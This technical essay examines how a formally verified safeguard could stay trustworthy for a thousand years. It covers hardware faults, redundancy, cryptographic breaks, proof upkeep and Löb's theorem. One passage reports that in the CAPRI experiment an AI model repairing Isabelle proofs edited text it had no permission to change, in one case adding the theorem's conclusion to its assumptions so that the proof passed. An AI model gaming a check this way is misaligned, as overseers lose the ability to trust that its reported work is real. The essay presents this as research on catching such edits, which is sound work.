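Adversaries are harder still to model. The closest equivalent of a conformance test is a red team, a group of experts hired to attack a system. In 2013 such a team took over an unmanned Boeing helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Engineers then rebuilt its mission computer's software on seL4. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while under attack from malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and full control of the part that ran the camera, but they could not affect the flight.

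The exercise was meant partly to uncover assumptions the designers had missed. It was strong evidence about the attacks skilled people could devise in 2017. Publishing a proof doesn't change how a processor behaves, but an attacker can read the proof's list of assumptions and start there. Results from one generation of attackers are weak evidence about the next, and AI has already greatly reduced the effort needed to search for faults.

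Institutions can also fail through ordinary oversights. While Kaashoek and Zeldovich were finishing their work on xv6, they asked an agent whether every part was complete. It replied that the theorem about surviving a crash was not, because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk each time. That assumption made the theorem worthless. An agent had recorded the problem earlier in a long document that neither researcher had read in full, so they corrected it only because they happened to ask.

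The assumption that somebody will keep asking is a large one for a safeguard that must last a thousand years. Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives a rough estimate of the odds. An assessor who knows only that an institution has followed a procedure for a century without a lapse should give it a 9 percent chance of doing so for another thousand years. Better information could raise that figure, but no institution has a record nearly long enough to justify a failure rate of once in 200,000 years.

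Where engineers can't make such an assumption safe, they can limit what depends on it. The xv6 theorem, for example, guarantees that the kernel stays intact whatever the user types. If a command overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about what appears on the screen, but the guarantee about the kernel still holds. For the pump, engineers could prove that if a technician bridges the interlock, a separate circuit sounds an alarm until someone removes the bridge. The proof would not assume that technicians leave the interlock alone, though the pump's safety would still depend on someone answering the alarm.

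## How far redundancy can suppress hardware faults

Engineers usually protect a system against failing hardware by installing extra copies of it. How well this works depends on why the hardware fails. A stray particle may flip a bit in a healthy chip, which then continues to work normally. A single chip may have a manufacturing defect or wear out, and sometimes compute wrong answers while other chips compute right ones. Or the design may contain an error, which every copy of the chip shares. Extra copies work very well against bit flips, work against faulty chips as long as someone keeps replacing them, and do nothing about design errors.

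### Chips that silently compute wrong answers

A faulty processor can give wrong results without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. Programmers had long assumed that a faulty processor would crash, but in 2021 two large operators reported silent corruption in their machines. *Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, described a few "mercurial" processor cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, from the company now called Meta, reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

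The rate of defective chips has not fallen since. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres give wrong results without signalling an error. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. They call these numbers a lower bound because tests miss some defective chips. Meta (2025) also reports a rate of about one device in a thousand for these faults, compared with one in a million for bit flips. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, found 39 percent more defective servers than the usual checks did in the same test programs, so the lower bound may be well below the true rate.

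Defective chips give correct outputs most of the time. Among processors that Google knew to be defective, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or one every 1,200 hours. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a randomly chosen chip gives a wrong output about once in 1.2 million hours. This estimate is rough because it treats a median as an average, but ByteDance's engineers found a similar rate by monitoring AI training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. The engineers traced all 18 to lasting faults in 13 GPUs, although the company had stress-tested its GPUs before putting them to work.

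### A fault in the middle of a proof check

A hardware fault in a proof checker is dangerous only if it makes the checker accept a false proof. Suppose a false proof has a million steps, one of which is invalid. A fault at any other step will probably garble a formula so that it no longer matches the next one, and the checker will reject the proof or crash. To cause a false acceptance, the fault has to strike while the checker compares the formulas at the invalid step, and change the result from "different" to "equal". A fault at a random step has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the invalid one. A few other places are just as sensitive, such as the memory cell that holds the final verdict, so the real chance is higher, but still small. If the proof is valid, the worst result is a needless rejection, and the engineers run the check again.

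A corrupted proof step is hardly ever another valid step. Most programs don't have this protection, because a corrupted number in an ordinary calculation is still a valid number. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) combined GPU benchmark programs with hardware faults and counted 25,000 silently wrong results against 28,000 detected errors and hangs.

The argument assumes that faults occur at random, so it doesn't hold if an attacker can flip chosen bits by row-hammer or a defective chip gets the same comparison wrong every time. Vavelidou and colleagues call an error consistent if an instruction always gives the same wrong output for the same inputs, and inconsistent if the output varies with what else the chip is doing. Repeating a check on the same chip can expose only inconsistent errors. They argue that defects that escape factory testing tend to cause inconsistent errors,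 because those are harder to find. Even inconsistent errors can take many runs to appear. When Lei and colleagues ran the same program 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong. Repeating the check on another chip is safer, since defects usually differ from chip to chip.

Engineers can take a week over an update and check it on as many machines as they like. The running safeguard is exposed all the time and has to be right when the danger comes. A single bit flip would do little harm to the pump interlock, which repeats its test ten times a second. But a defective chip that always judges 81 to be less than 80 would leave the pump running. If the controller gets a new chip every ten years, it will use 100 in a thousand years, and at one defective chip per thousand there is a 10 percent chance that at least one of them is bad. (The published rates are for data-centre processors. Simple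 controller chips may do better.)

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

An update check can require several computers to agree unanimously, because engineers can rerun it after a false rejection. A running safeguard often can't require unanimity, since a needless shutdown may also be dangerous, so engineers have it follow the majority vote of three controllers. But the device that counts the votes can also fail. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out what voting can achieve in that case in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956).

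Suppose three parts each give a wrong answer with probability x, independently of one another. The majority is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. If the voter then reports the opposite of the majority with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

If each input is wrong with probability x = 10 percent and the voter errs with probability ε = 1 percent, the output is wrong 3.7 percent of the time. Feeding three such outputs into another voter lowers the error rate to 1.4 percent, and further rounds settle just above 1 percent. With ε at 20 percent and the same inputs, the error rate is 22 percent after one round and 27 after two, and it continues towards 50, which is a coin toss. Voting can move the error rate away from 50 percent only if ε is below 1/6, because close to 50 each round multiplies the distance from 50 by 1.5(1 − 2ε), and that factor must be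 above 1. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, determined the exact threshold for formulas built from gates with any odd number of inputs.

Even below the threshold, the error in this scheme can't be less than ε, because the last voter may fail. Von Neumann got around this by sending every signal along a bundle of wires and taking the value that most of them carry. Voters placed along the bundle reduce the share of wires that are wrong. If 10 percent are wrong, only about 2.8 percent are wrong after one round of reliable voting among random groups of three. With enough wires, the chance that the bundle as a whole carries the wrong message can be made as small as required. According to Gacs and Reif (1988), replacing a circuit of n perfect parts takes a number of unreliable parts that grows like n log n. For the pump, the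 redundancy would have to extend to the power supply, for example with two relays in series, either of which can cut the current.

Modern chips have error rates far below the threshold of one in six, but the assumption that the parts fail independently is harder to satisfy.

### Three checks that must agree

Suppose three computers check the same false proof, and hardware faults give each a 10⁻⁶ chance of accepting it. This is pessimistic, because by Google's figures it is roughly the chance of any wrong output at all during an hour's work on a random chip. If the failures are independent and all three must accept, the chance of a false acceptance is

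10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Now suppose that 1 percent of each computer's failures have a cause that hits all three at once. The chance becomes

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 10⁻⁸

which is ten billion times higher. A fourth computer would leave it at 10⁻⁸. Cutting the shared failures from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would bring it down to 10⁻⁹.

A chance of 10⁻⁸ is still low enough for checking updates. Even if every update came with a false proof, it would be well below the average allowance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for each part of the trusted base. But this assumes that only 1 percent of failures have a common cause. If half did, the chance would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is over the allowance.

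Common causes can be as mundane as heat or a shared power supply. Some early Intel 386 processors got 32-bit multiplications wrong at particular temperatures, voltages and clock speeds, because the layout left too little electrical margin. Three of them in the same hot cabinet might well have failed together.

### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 the number theorist Thomas Nicely noticed that a Pentium, then Intel's newest processor, gave a wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Nicely got a wrong value on three different Pentium computers and the right one on older machines. A vote among the three Pentiums would not have caught the error, because all three would have given the same wrong value.

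To divide quickly, the Pentium looked up each digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. A random division used one of them about once in 9 billion times. Because every Pentium had the same faulty table, the chance that three of them would agree on a wrong answer was also about one in 9 billion, not the cube of that probability, as it would be if their failures were independent.

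The Pentium's division fault was rarer for some users than for others. Intel estimated that an average user would meet it once in 27,000 years. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) subtracted a millionth from each of a set of whole numbers below 100, divided the results by one another, and found that about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. Pratt also explains that testing was likely to miss the fault because engineers who try to exercise every part of a design write no tests for table entries they believe the processor can never reach.

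Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Its later processors accept microcode patches, which correct their internal instructions and make such faults cheaper to repair. But each patch is another update that changes the machine earlier proofs were about.

### Different designs, and proofs about designs

Nicely's older computers were right because they had a different design. Intel's previous processor, the 486, used ordinary binary long division and had no such table. Comparing results across processors works well for proof checking, because a proof is either valid or not, whatever processor the checker runs on. Before installing an update, engineers can require the checker to accept its proof on chips of unrelated design.

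It is hard to know how independent two chip designs are. Chip designers learn from the same textbooks and may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Spectre, for example, affected nearly all fast processors, whoever made them.

Engineers can also prove that a design is right. In the Pentium's method, p is the part of the number still to be divided and d is the divisor, and p/d has to stay between −8/3 and 8/3. At each step the processor picks a digit q, subtracts q × d and multiplies the remainder by 4, so the new ratio is

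4(p/d − q)

At the upper limit, choosing q = 2 gives 4(8/3 − 2) = 8/3, which is just within range, but choosing q = 0 gives 32/3, from which the division can't recover. An attempt to prove that the ratio always stays in range would have failed at the five bad entries, however rarely the processor reached them.

Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote that the engineers did have a proof that the table was right, but that the proof was faulty and the testers trusted it. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects this account, partly because Colwell says the table came from the 486, which had no such table. Whatever happened, Pratt thinks checking such a proof by hand is worse than useless, because people who feel reassured by the hand check see little point in having a machine check the proof.

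A proof about a design doesn't cover a badly made chip, and it depends on a formal model that may be wrong, as the official RISC-V model was. So engineers need both proofs and spare hardware. Adding chips can reduce the risk from bit flips and individual defects almost as far as they want, especially when checking updates, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a design or environment that the chips share. That risk falls only as engineers find designs that really differ or prove existing ones correct.

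### Repair and replacement

Without maintenance, redundancy eventually makes failure more likely. Suppose each of three voting controllers has a 1 percent chance per year of developing a lasting fault. After a century without repairs, a single controller would have a 63 percent chance of having failed, while the chance that a majority of the three had failed would be 70 percent.

Regular inspection changes this completely. If engineers inspect the controllers at intervals of T years and replace any faulty one, and each develops faults at a rate of λ per year, the chance that two fail in the same interval is about 3(λT)². There are 1/T intervals in a year, so the system fails at a rate of about

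3λ²T per year

With λ at 1 percent and an inspection every 50 days, the rate is 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Daily inspections reduce it to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is within the 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year that optimists can allow for hardware and surroundings together.

Inspections miss many faults, although the formula assumes they find every one. Meta runs dedicated tests on its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and faster ones in between. But *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual synthetic tests miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. Another of ByteDance's faulty GPUs passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later. Temperature readings, clock speeds and the chips' own error counters were normal, so the paper concludes that such faults can be detected only by checking the outputs. Voting controllers can do this constantly by comparing their answers.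 For an interlock that rarely has to act, engineers would also need to feed in false readings above 80 degrees, because a fault in the shut-off path may not show at normal temperatures.

GPUs can also become defective with age. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, only a quarter failed in tests before use, while 40 percent began to fail about a year after installation, and their error rates then typically rose. Engineers should therefore replace chips on a schedule, even those that seem to work. They should not replace all three at once, because the new chips would be the same age and probably from the same batch.

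Stored copies of proofs and specifications also need to be compared regularly, because information held in unreliable parts decays (Gács, 1986). *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 41-month study of 1.53 million disks that found more than 400,000 cases of corrupted data. About 30,000 of them were found only through scrubbing, in which a program routinely reads the stored data to check for errors.

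Maintaining this redundancy requires a supply of working chips for as long as the safeguard lasts. Three controllers that each get a new chip every ten years will use 300 in a thousand years. No factory is likely to make the same chip for that long, so the replacements will eventually have a new design, and the old proofs will be about a chip that is no longer made.

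## Whether the trusted base must change over millennia

The chips that run a safeguard will go out of production many times in a thousand years, so at least part of the trusted base has to change. But the logic, the proof checker and the specification are texts, and engineers could keep them unchanged while replacing the hardware. Each replacement may introduce a fault, though a base that is never replaced may become unsuitable as its surroundings change.

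### The case for freezing the base

HOL Light's core has about 400 lines, which an expert can read in a day. Logicians could study it for a thousand years, and each failed attempt to break it would make a remaining fault less likely. A correct checker also stays correct, because whether a step follows from the rules does not change over time. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right that digital copies can be kept intact that long, storing the checker is a minor problem.

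Running an old checker on new hardware is harder, because a program compiled for one type of processor does not run on another. Raymond Lorie, a researcher at IBM, worked on the same problem for digital archives around 2000. He proposed storing each document with a program that decodes it, written for an imaginary machine called the Universal Virtual Computer. The machine is simple enough to describe fully in a short document. Readers centuries later would write an interpreter, a program that makes their own computer behave like the imaginary one, and could then run every program in the archive.

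The same method would work for a proof checker. Engineers would compile it once for the virtual machine and never change it. Each new generation of hardware would need only a new interpreter. Engineers could test the interpreter by checking every stored proof, and a large collection of false ones, on both the old and the new computers. Any difference in the verdicts would reveal a fault.

The safeguard itself could run this way too. If the pump interlock's proof is about the virtual machine's instructions, it remains valid when the chip changes, and engineers only have to prove that the new interpreter carries out those instructions correctly. The interlock tests the temperature just ten times a second, so a slow interpreter would be fast enough. But the virtual machine doesn't include the sensors or wiring, and a new sensor might send its readings in Fahrenheit. An interpreter that computes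 every result correctly could also still leak secrets through timing, as processors vulnerable to Spectre did.

Keeping the frozen part small may also keep the proofs about it short. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a critical history of the field, cites a study of seL4 and other large projects suggesting that a proof's size grows with the square of the size of its statement. On that pattern, a virtual machine with a description ten times as long would need proofs roughly a hundred times as long.

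### Faults and changing aims

A checker that never changes keeps its bugs. The June 2026 version of the Lean kernel, for example, would still accept the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which the developers blocked in July with a same-day fix. Engineers who promise never to change the checker would have to either leave such a bug unfixed or add other programs that reject the known attacks, and those programs would then be part of the trusted base.

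People's aims change too. A town may grow up beside the plant, or a later generation may accept less risk. A specification frozen today would bind later generations to a judgement they had no part in and might consider reckless. The specification is therefore the part of the trusted base that is hardest to justify freezing completely, even though every change to it may add a mistake.

### When the cryptography fails

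A controller that demands a proof for every ordinary update can accept those updates from anyone. But no proof can show that a new specification is what people want, so the controller must check that a proposal to change the specification or the checker comes from the people entitled to make it. It usually does this with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given file and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Someone who can forge signatures can replace the trusted base itself, regardless of what has been proved about the old one.

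Most signature schemes rest on the belief that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. Nobody has proved this for the problems in common use, so a new idea can break a scheme whose software has no bugs.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each company, in its own tests of unreleased AI models, had discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods on which the internet relies. No programmer introduced these flaws, because they lie in the mathematics itself and were there from the start. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement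 whether the weaknesses extend to the signatures on software updates.

Three days earlier, eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had backed a US government call to adopt the post-quantum standards as soon as possible, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own transition to take several more years, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. A safeguard with its signature check burned into read-only memory could not switch to the new standards.

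These weaknesses went unnoticed through years of public use, which is evidence against the idea that long study will make a frozen base safe. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a scheme that has survived 50 years of attacks has an even chance of surviving another 50, but only a 5 percent chance of surviving another thousand. A proof checker is less vulnerable to later discoveries because people can prove that it follows its rules, as they have for Candle, and nothing discovered later can undo a correct proof.

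New schemes can fail as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. The attack affected no system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is just choosing new ones. Green makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. Even then, signatures might survive longer than most public-key encryption, since cryptographers can build them from hash functions alone, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. NIST standardised a hash-based signature scheme in 2024.

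The timing of replacement matters more for signature schemes than for most parts of the trusted base. Normally the maintainers use the old scheme to sign the message that introduces its successor. If an attacker breaks the old scheme before that switch, the controller cannot distinguish the maintainers' message from a forgery.

One protection is to require several signatures based on unrelated mathematics. Suppose someone breaks each scheme at a rate of λ per year, and the maintainers need T years to notice and replace a broken one. With two schemes, an attacker can forge both signatures only if the second breaks while the first is still awaiting replacement. The rates at which all the schemes are broken at once are then roughly

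2λ²T per year for two schemes

3λ³T² per year for three

If each scheme breaks once a century and a replacement takes one year, a safeguard with a single scheme would be exposed about ten times in a thousand years. With two schemes, the chance of any exposure in that time would be 18 percent, and with three, about 0.3 percent. But an attacker who breaks a scheme has good reason to hide it. If noticing the break and replacing the scheme takes ten years, the chance with three schemes rises to about 26 percent. These figures also depend on the breaks being independent, and one advance in AI could weaken several schemes in the same year.

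### What it takes to keep proofs alive

When the base changes, the proofs that rely on it may need repair. Klein and colleagues describe how seL4's developers have kept its proofs up to date since July 2009, checking every proof automatically after each code change. The table gives the effort some changes required. The figure for reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message, comes from *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*.

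| Change to seL4 | Effort to prove it or update the proofs |
| --- | --- |
| A small optimisation that took a day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| A faster route for common messages between programs | 5 person-months |
| A redesign of the scheduler | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | about a person-year |
| A specification that leaves no choices open, needed for the confidentiality proof | 18.5 person-months |

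In a message to the seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting the effort needed to update the proof "a bit of a black art", because a change to something central can invalidate much of it. He thought the team could keep up with the work. But the high effort had partly frozen the kernel, though nobody had decided to freeze it. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, quotes a review of seL4's history which found that verification creates "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel".

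The seL4 kernel has still changed a good deal. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the three major releases of 2026 all require updates to programs that use the kernel's interface directly. Supporting more types of hardware adds to the work. According to a talk from the seL4 Foundation, updating the proofs for a new platform takes a few days to a few weeks, but the number of combinations to check keeps growing, and so does the maintenance work.

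Proofs also need an institution to pay for their upkeep. In May 2021, less than twelve years after the first proof, Australia's national science agency dropped the research group that had created seL4. In *The seL4 Report*, Heiser (2022) describes the group as "on life support" that year, with temporary funding from its university. The proofs survived, partly because of the university's support.

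The Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of proofs for Isabelle, has a slightly longer record. It first appeared online in 2004, according to *An Evaluation of the Archive of Formal Proofs* (MacKenzie, Fleuriot and Vaughan, 2021), and had grown to 4.8 million lines by 2025, according to *Growing Mathlib* (2025). Its maintainers chose to keep entries working as Isabelle changed rather than leave them as submitted. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) acknowledges that this puts a burden on Isabelle's developers, and *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (2022) confirms that they make most of the repairs themselves. The archive therefore shows that proofs can be kept working for two decades if people repair them, but it does not show that untouched proofs last that long.

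Without such repairs, proofs can stop working within months. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive maintained by AI agents, where unchanged projects were tested with newer versions of Lean and its libraries. One upgrade broke 44 of 59 projects, another broke 100 of 143, and the mildest broke 3 of 148. Agents then repaired the failures. These failures are safe because the system rejects a proof it used to accept, but they could delay an urgent update.

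Much of this breakage is avoidable. Proofs usually break at the search step, because a library has renamed something or a tactic behaves differently. If engineers store the finished proof term along with every definition it uses, a frozen kernel will give the same result in a thousand years, provided the computer running it works correctly. The upkeep figures therefore mainly reflect the work of changing the base or the product, and they strengthen the case for freezing the checker.

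### Repairs by AI

AI has greatly reduced the labour needed to repair proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to restore the proofs after 25 updates to the xv6 kernel, which took 39.5 hours of agent time in total. At the same average, one agent could handle 10,000 updates in less than two years. An earlier estimate for a system like seL4 was 2,000 person-years of expert labour. The researchers still had to prompt the agents about six times per update, so someone who understood the project had to be present.

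Many proofs that break when a program is rearranged are trivial to repair. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding a single name repaired 109 of the 139 broken proofs to which that edit could apply.

Harder repairs give an AI model more opportunity to change the wrong thing. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) gave a model twelve broken Isabelle proofs to repair, over 180 runs in total. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of those the model had changed text it had no permission to change. In one, it had added the theorem's conclusion to the assumptions, which made the proof easy. Isabelle correctly accepted this proof, since the altered theorem was true.

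Woodcock and colleagues caught these cases with a second program, which compares every byte outside the permitted region with the original. In one version of the experiment, the model saw and replaced only the body of the proof. It made no forbidden changes and 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, compared with 31 when it could edit the whole file. Two fewer repairs seems a small loss for a safeguard. However, the comparison program is unverified and becomes another part of the trusted base.

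Moving to a different proof system is now feasible too. After finishing their work in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to move all 1.6 million lines to Lean. When one of them switched the project over, the other barely noticed. The Lean version was about half as long, and Lean checked it about five times faster.

But the move also brought the error in translating "and" and "or" into the trusted base. Unlike the Rocq version, the Lean model evaluated both sides of an "and" even when the first was false, so it could carry out actions that the real processor would skip. The agent found the error during the move, and the researchers corrected the translation tool. If the error had been in a part of the model that the proofs hardly used, it could easily have gone unnoticed.

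All these records are very short. seL4's proofs are 17 years old, the archive is 22, and the evidence on repairs by AI covers months. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, an assessor who knew only that the archive had lasted 22 years should give it about a 2 percent chance of lasting another thousand years.

### One base or a hundred

Suppose a trusted base has a 1 percent chance of containing a fatal latent fault. If people use it throughout, it contributes 1 percent to the risk, whether it serves for ten years or a thousand. If they replace it 100 times, and each new base has its own 1 percent chance, the probability that at least one replacement is faulty is

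1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

This is the strongest numerical argument for freezing, but it assumes that a fatal fault always does its damage before the next replacement. Suppose instead that a faulty base causes a disaster about once in a thousand years. A frozen base then has a 0.63 percent chance of disaster over the millennium. If the base is replaced every ten years, each faulty base has only a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster during its service, and the total chance is about 1 percent. If a faulty base causes a disaster about once in ten years, the totals are 1 percent for the frozen base and 47 percent for the replacements. Frequent replacement is therefore most dangerous when faults cause disasters quickly, and a trial is also most likely to find those faults.

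During a trial, engineers run the old and new bases side by side and install an update only if both accept it. Let q be the chance that a new base has a fatal fault, and d the chance that the trial reveals such a fault. After the trial they keep the old base in reserve, so that they can go back to it. Let r be the chance that going back prevents the disaster when the trial has missed the fault. Each replacement then adds a risk of

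a = q × (1 − d) × (1 − r)

and the chance of at least one disaster in m replacements is 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ. The table takes q as 1 percent and leaves out the original base's own 1 percent.

| Arrangement for 100 replacements | Chance of at least one disaster |
| --- | --- |
| No trial, no way back | 63% |
| Trials reveal 90% of fatal faults | 9.5% |
| Trials reveal 90%, and going back prevents 80% of the remaining disasters | 2.0% |
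| Trials reveal 99%, no way back | 1.0% |

Good trials could thus reduce the risk from 100 replacements to that of a single untested base, but they may have to be long. If a fault appears once in ten years on average, a trial must last 23 years to reveal it with 90 percent probability and 46 years for 99 percent. If the base is replaced every decade, trials this long would require testing several generations of it at once.

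A trial that reveals no problems is also little evidence that a checker is sound, because honest authors rarely hit soundness bugs. Engineers would need to attack the new checker with the strongest models available.

Another arrangement requires two differently designed bases to approve every update, with engineers replacing the bases alternately. If each has a 1 percent chance of a fatal fault, independently of the other, both are faulty with probability 1 in 10,000. Over 100 successive pairs, the risk is at most 1 percent. If a new base repeats its partner's fault a tenth of the time, the bound rises to 10 percent. The arrangement protects only against false approvals, and it roughly doubles the chance that a fault will block an urgent repair to the safeguard.

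Keeping the ability to return to an old trusted base also has risks, because an attacker who knows a flaw in the old base may try to force a return to it. If engineers replaced the old base because its cryptography was broken, they must make returning to it impossible, or the attacker could get in again. The ability to return also doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic.

### What a frozen base risks

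The figure of 1 percent for a frozen base holds only if the base's surroundings also stay the same. Cloudflare's bot-protection software had not changed on the day it failed. Time alone can also break an assumption. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that xv6 relied on its 32-bit process numbers never running out, but at one new process per second, they run out after 68 years. The researchers corrected this because they could not otherwise prove that every process has its own number. A proof that covers all future time can therefore expose such limits in advance, but not new attacks, new kinds of pump or the loss of the last people who understand the system.

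This risk probably grows with the time since anyone last adapted the base. As a simple model, let the chance of a fatal mismatch be βt per year when t years have passed since the last replacement. If engineers replace the base every T years, and each replacement adds a risk of a, the average risk per year is

a/T + βT/2

The first term falls as replacements become rarer, and the second rises. The sum is smallest when T = √(2a/β).

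If a is 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to trials that reveal 90 percent of fatal faults, and β is one in a million, the best interval is about 45 years, with a total risk of 4.4 percent over a thousand years. Replacing the base every ten years would give a risk of 10 percent. Never replacing it would give 39 percent, on top of the original 1 percent. Nobody has measured β, and a smaller value would make the best interval longer. If β were one in a billion, the best interval would exceed a thousand years, and freezing the base would be the right choice.

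The value of β also differs between parts of the base. It should be close to zero for a fixed logic and a small checker that runs on a virtual machine, since almost no outside change can make them wrong. It is much higher for signature schemes, models of real processors and assumptions about attackers. It makes sense to freeze the checker unless somebody finds a fault in it, and to plan from the start to replace the rest.

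Suppose 90 of the 100 replacements change only the interpreter under the virtual machine, and each new interpreter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fault because it is small and comes with its own proof. The other ten change the frozen part and carry a risk of 1 in 1,000 each. Together, the 100 replacements add a risk of about 1.9 percent over the millennium, compared with 9.5 percent if all of them changed the frozen part. Both fault rates are guesses, but the reduction depends mainly on how many replacements leave the frozen part alone.

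## Whether an old trusted base can certify its successor

Engineers who replace a proof checker could use the old one to approve the new one. They would write a proof that the new checker is correct, and install the new checker only if the old one accepted the proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out one kind of approval, but most replacements can do without it. The common objection that the theorems make this method impossible is therefore too broad.

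### What Gödel and Löb proved

A theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. Proofs are texts, and texts can be encoded as numbers, so a theory T that includes basic arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Logicians write □φ for "T proves φ" and ⊥ for False. The claim that T is consistent, meaning that it never proves False, is written ¬□⊥.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to any such theory whose axioms a program can list. If T is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, the statement of its own consistency. This is no reason to doubt T, since a stronger theory may prove T consistent, as set theory does for Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

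Löb's theorem (1955) is more general:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it proves φ anyway. The argument needs three facts:

- If T proves φ, it also proves □φ, by checking the proof step by step.
- T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ), because two proofs can be joined into a third.
- T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside T.

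Löb used a self-referring sentence ψ for which T proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

Suppose T proves ψ. Then it proves □ψ → φ, and by the first fact it proves □ψ, so it proves φ. By the other two facts, this argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. If T also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ and, by the argument we started with, φ.

When φ is False, the statement □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the claim that the theory is consistent. A theory that proved its own consistency would therefore prove False. So a consistent theory cannot prove that everything it proves is true, because that claim includes the case of False.

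Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by changing the assumptions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like ψ, and proposes two logics that avoid this. For a proof checker, the three facts are hard to give up because they hold for any reasonable theory whose proofs a program can check. Limiting memory does not easily avoid the problem either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

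### Successors with weaker theories

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes what this means for systems that replace themselves. The paper is about AI systems, but the pump controller can serve as an example.

Suppose the controller installs an update b only with a proof in T that b is safe. Someone proposes a new controller with the same rule, and the old one requires a proof in T that the new one will install only safe updates. Nobody knows yet what those updates will be, so the proof has to cover all of them. It can easily establish that the new controller installs b only if T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b really is safe, it also needs

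□(b is safe) → b is safe

for every b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for updates that it already proves safe. The old controller therefore has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

An old trusted base can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. From a starting theory T₀, we can build a stronger theory T₁ by adding the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A controller that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The controller that uses T₀ can still check ordinary updates, but it cannot approve another controller in this way.

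This is hardly a problem when the number of replacements is finite. A safeguard that will replace its checker ten times can start with T₁₀. Updates that keep the same checker don't use up any levels. The number of replacements doesn't have to be known at the start. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, set theory proves that every theory in the sequence is sound, so a first controller that uses set theory can choose the number of levels when it approves its successor.

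The extra levels add little doubt. Anyone who believes that T₀ proves only true statements has the same reason to believe T₁, and then T₂. If T₀ is wrong, every level shares the error. The weaker theories are also no worse for everyday work, since a proof about a pump is unlikely to need an assumption about the soundness of T₅.

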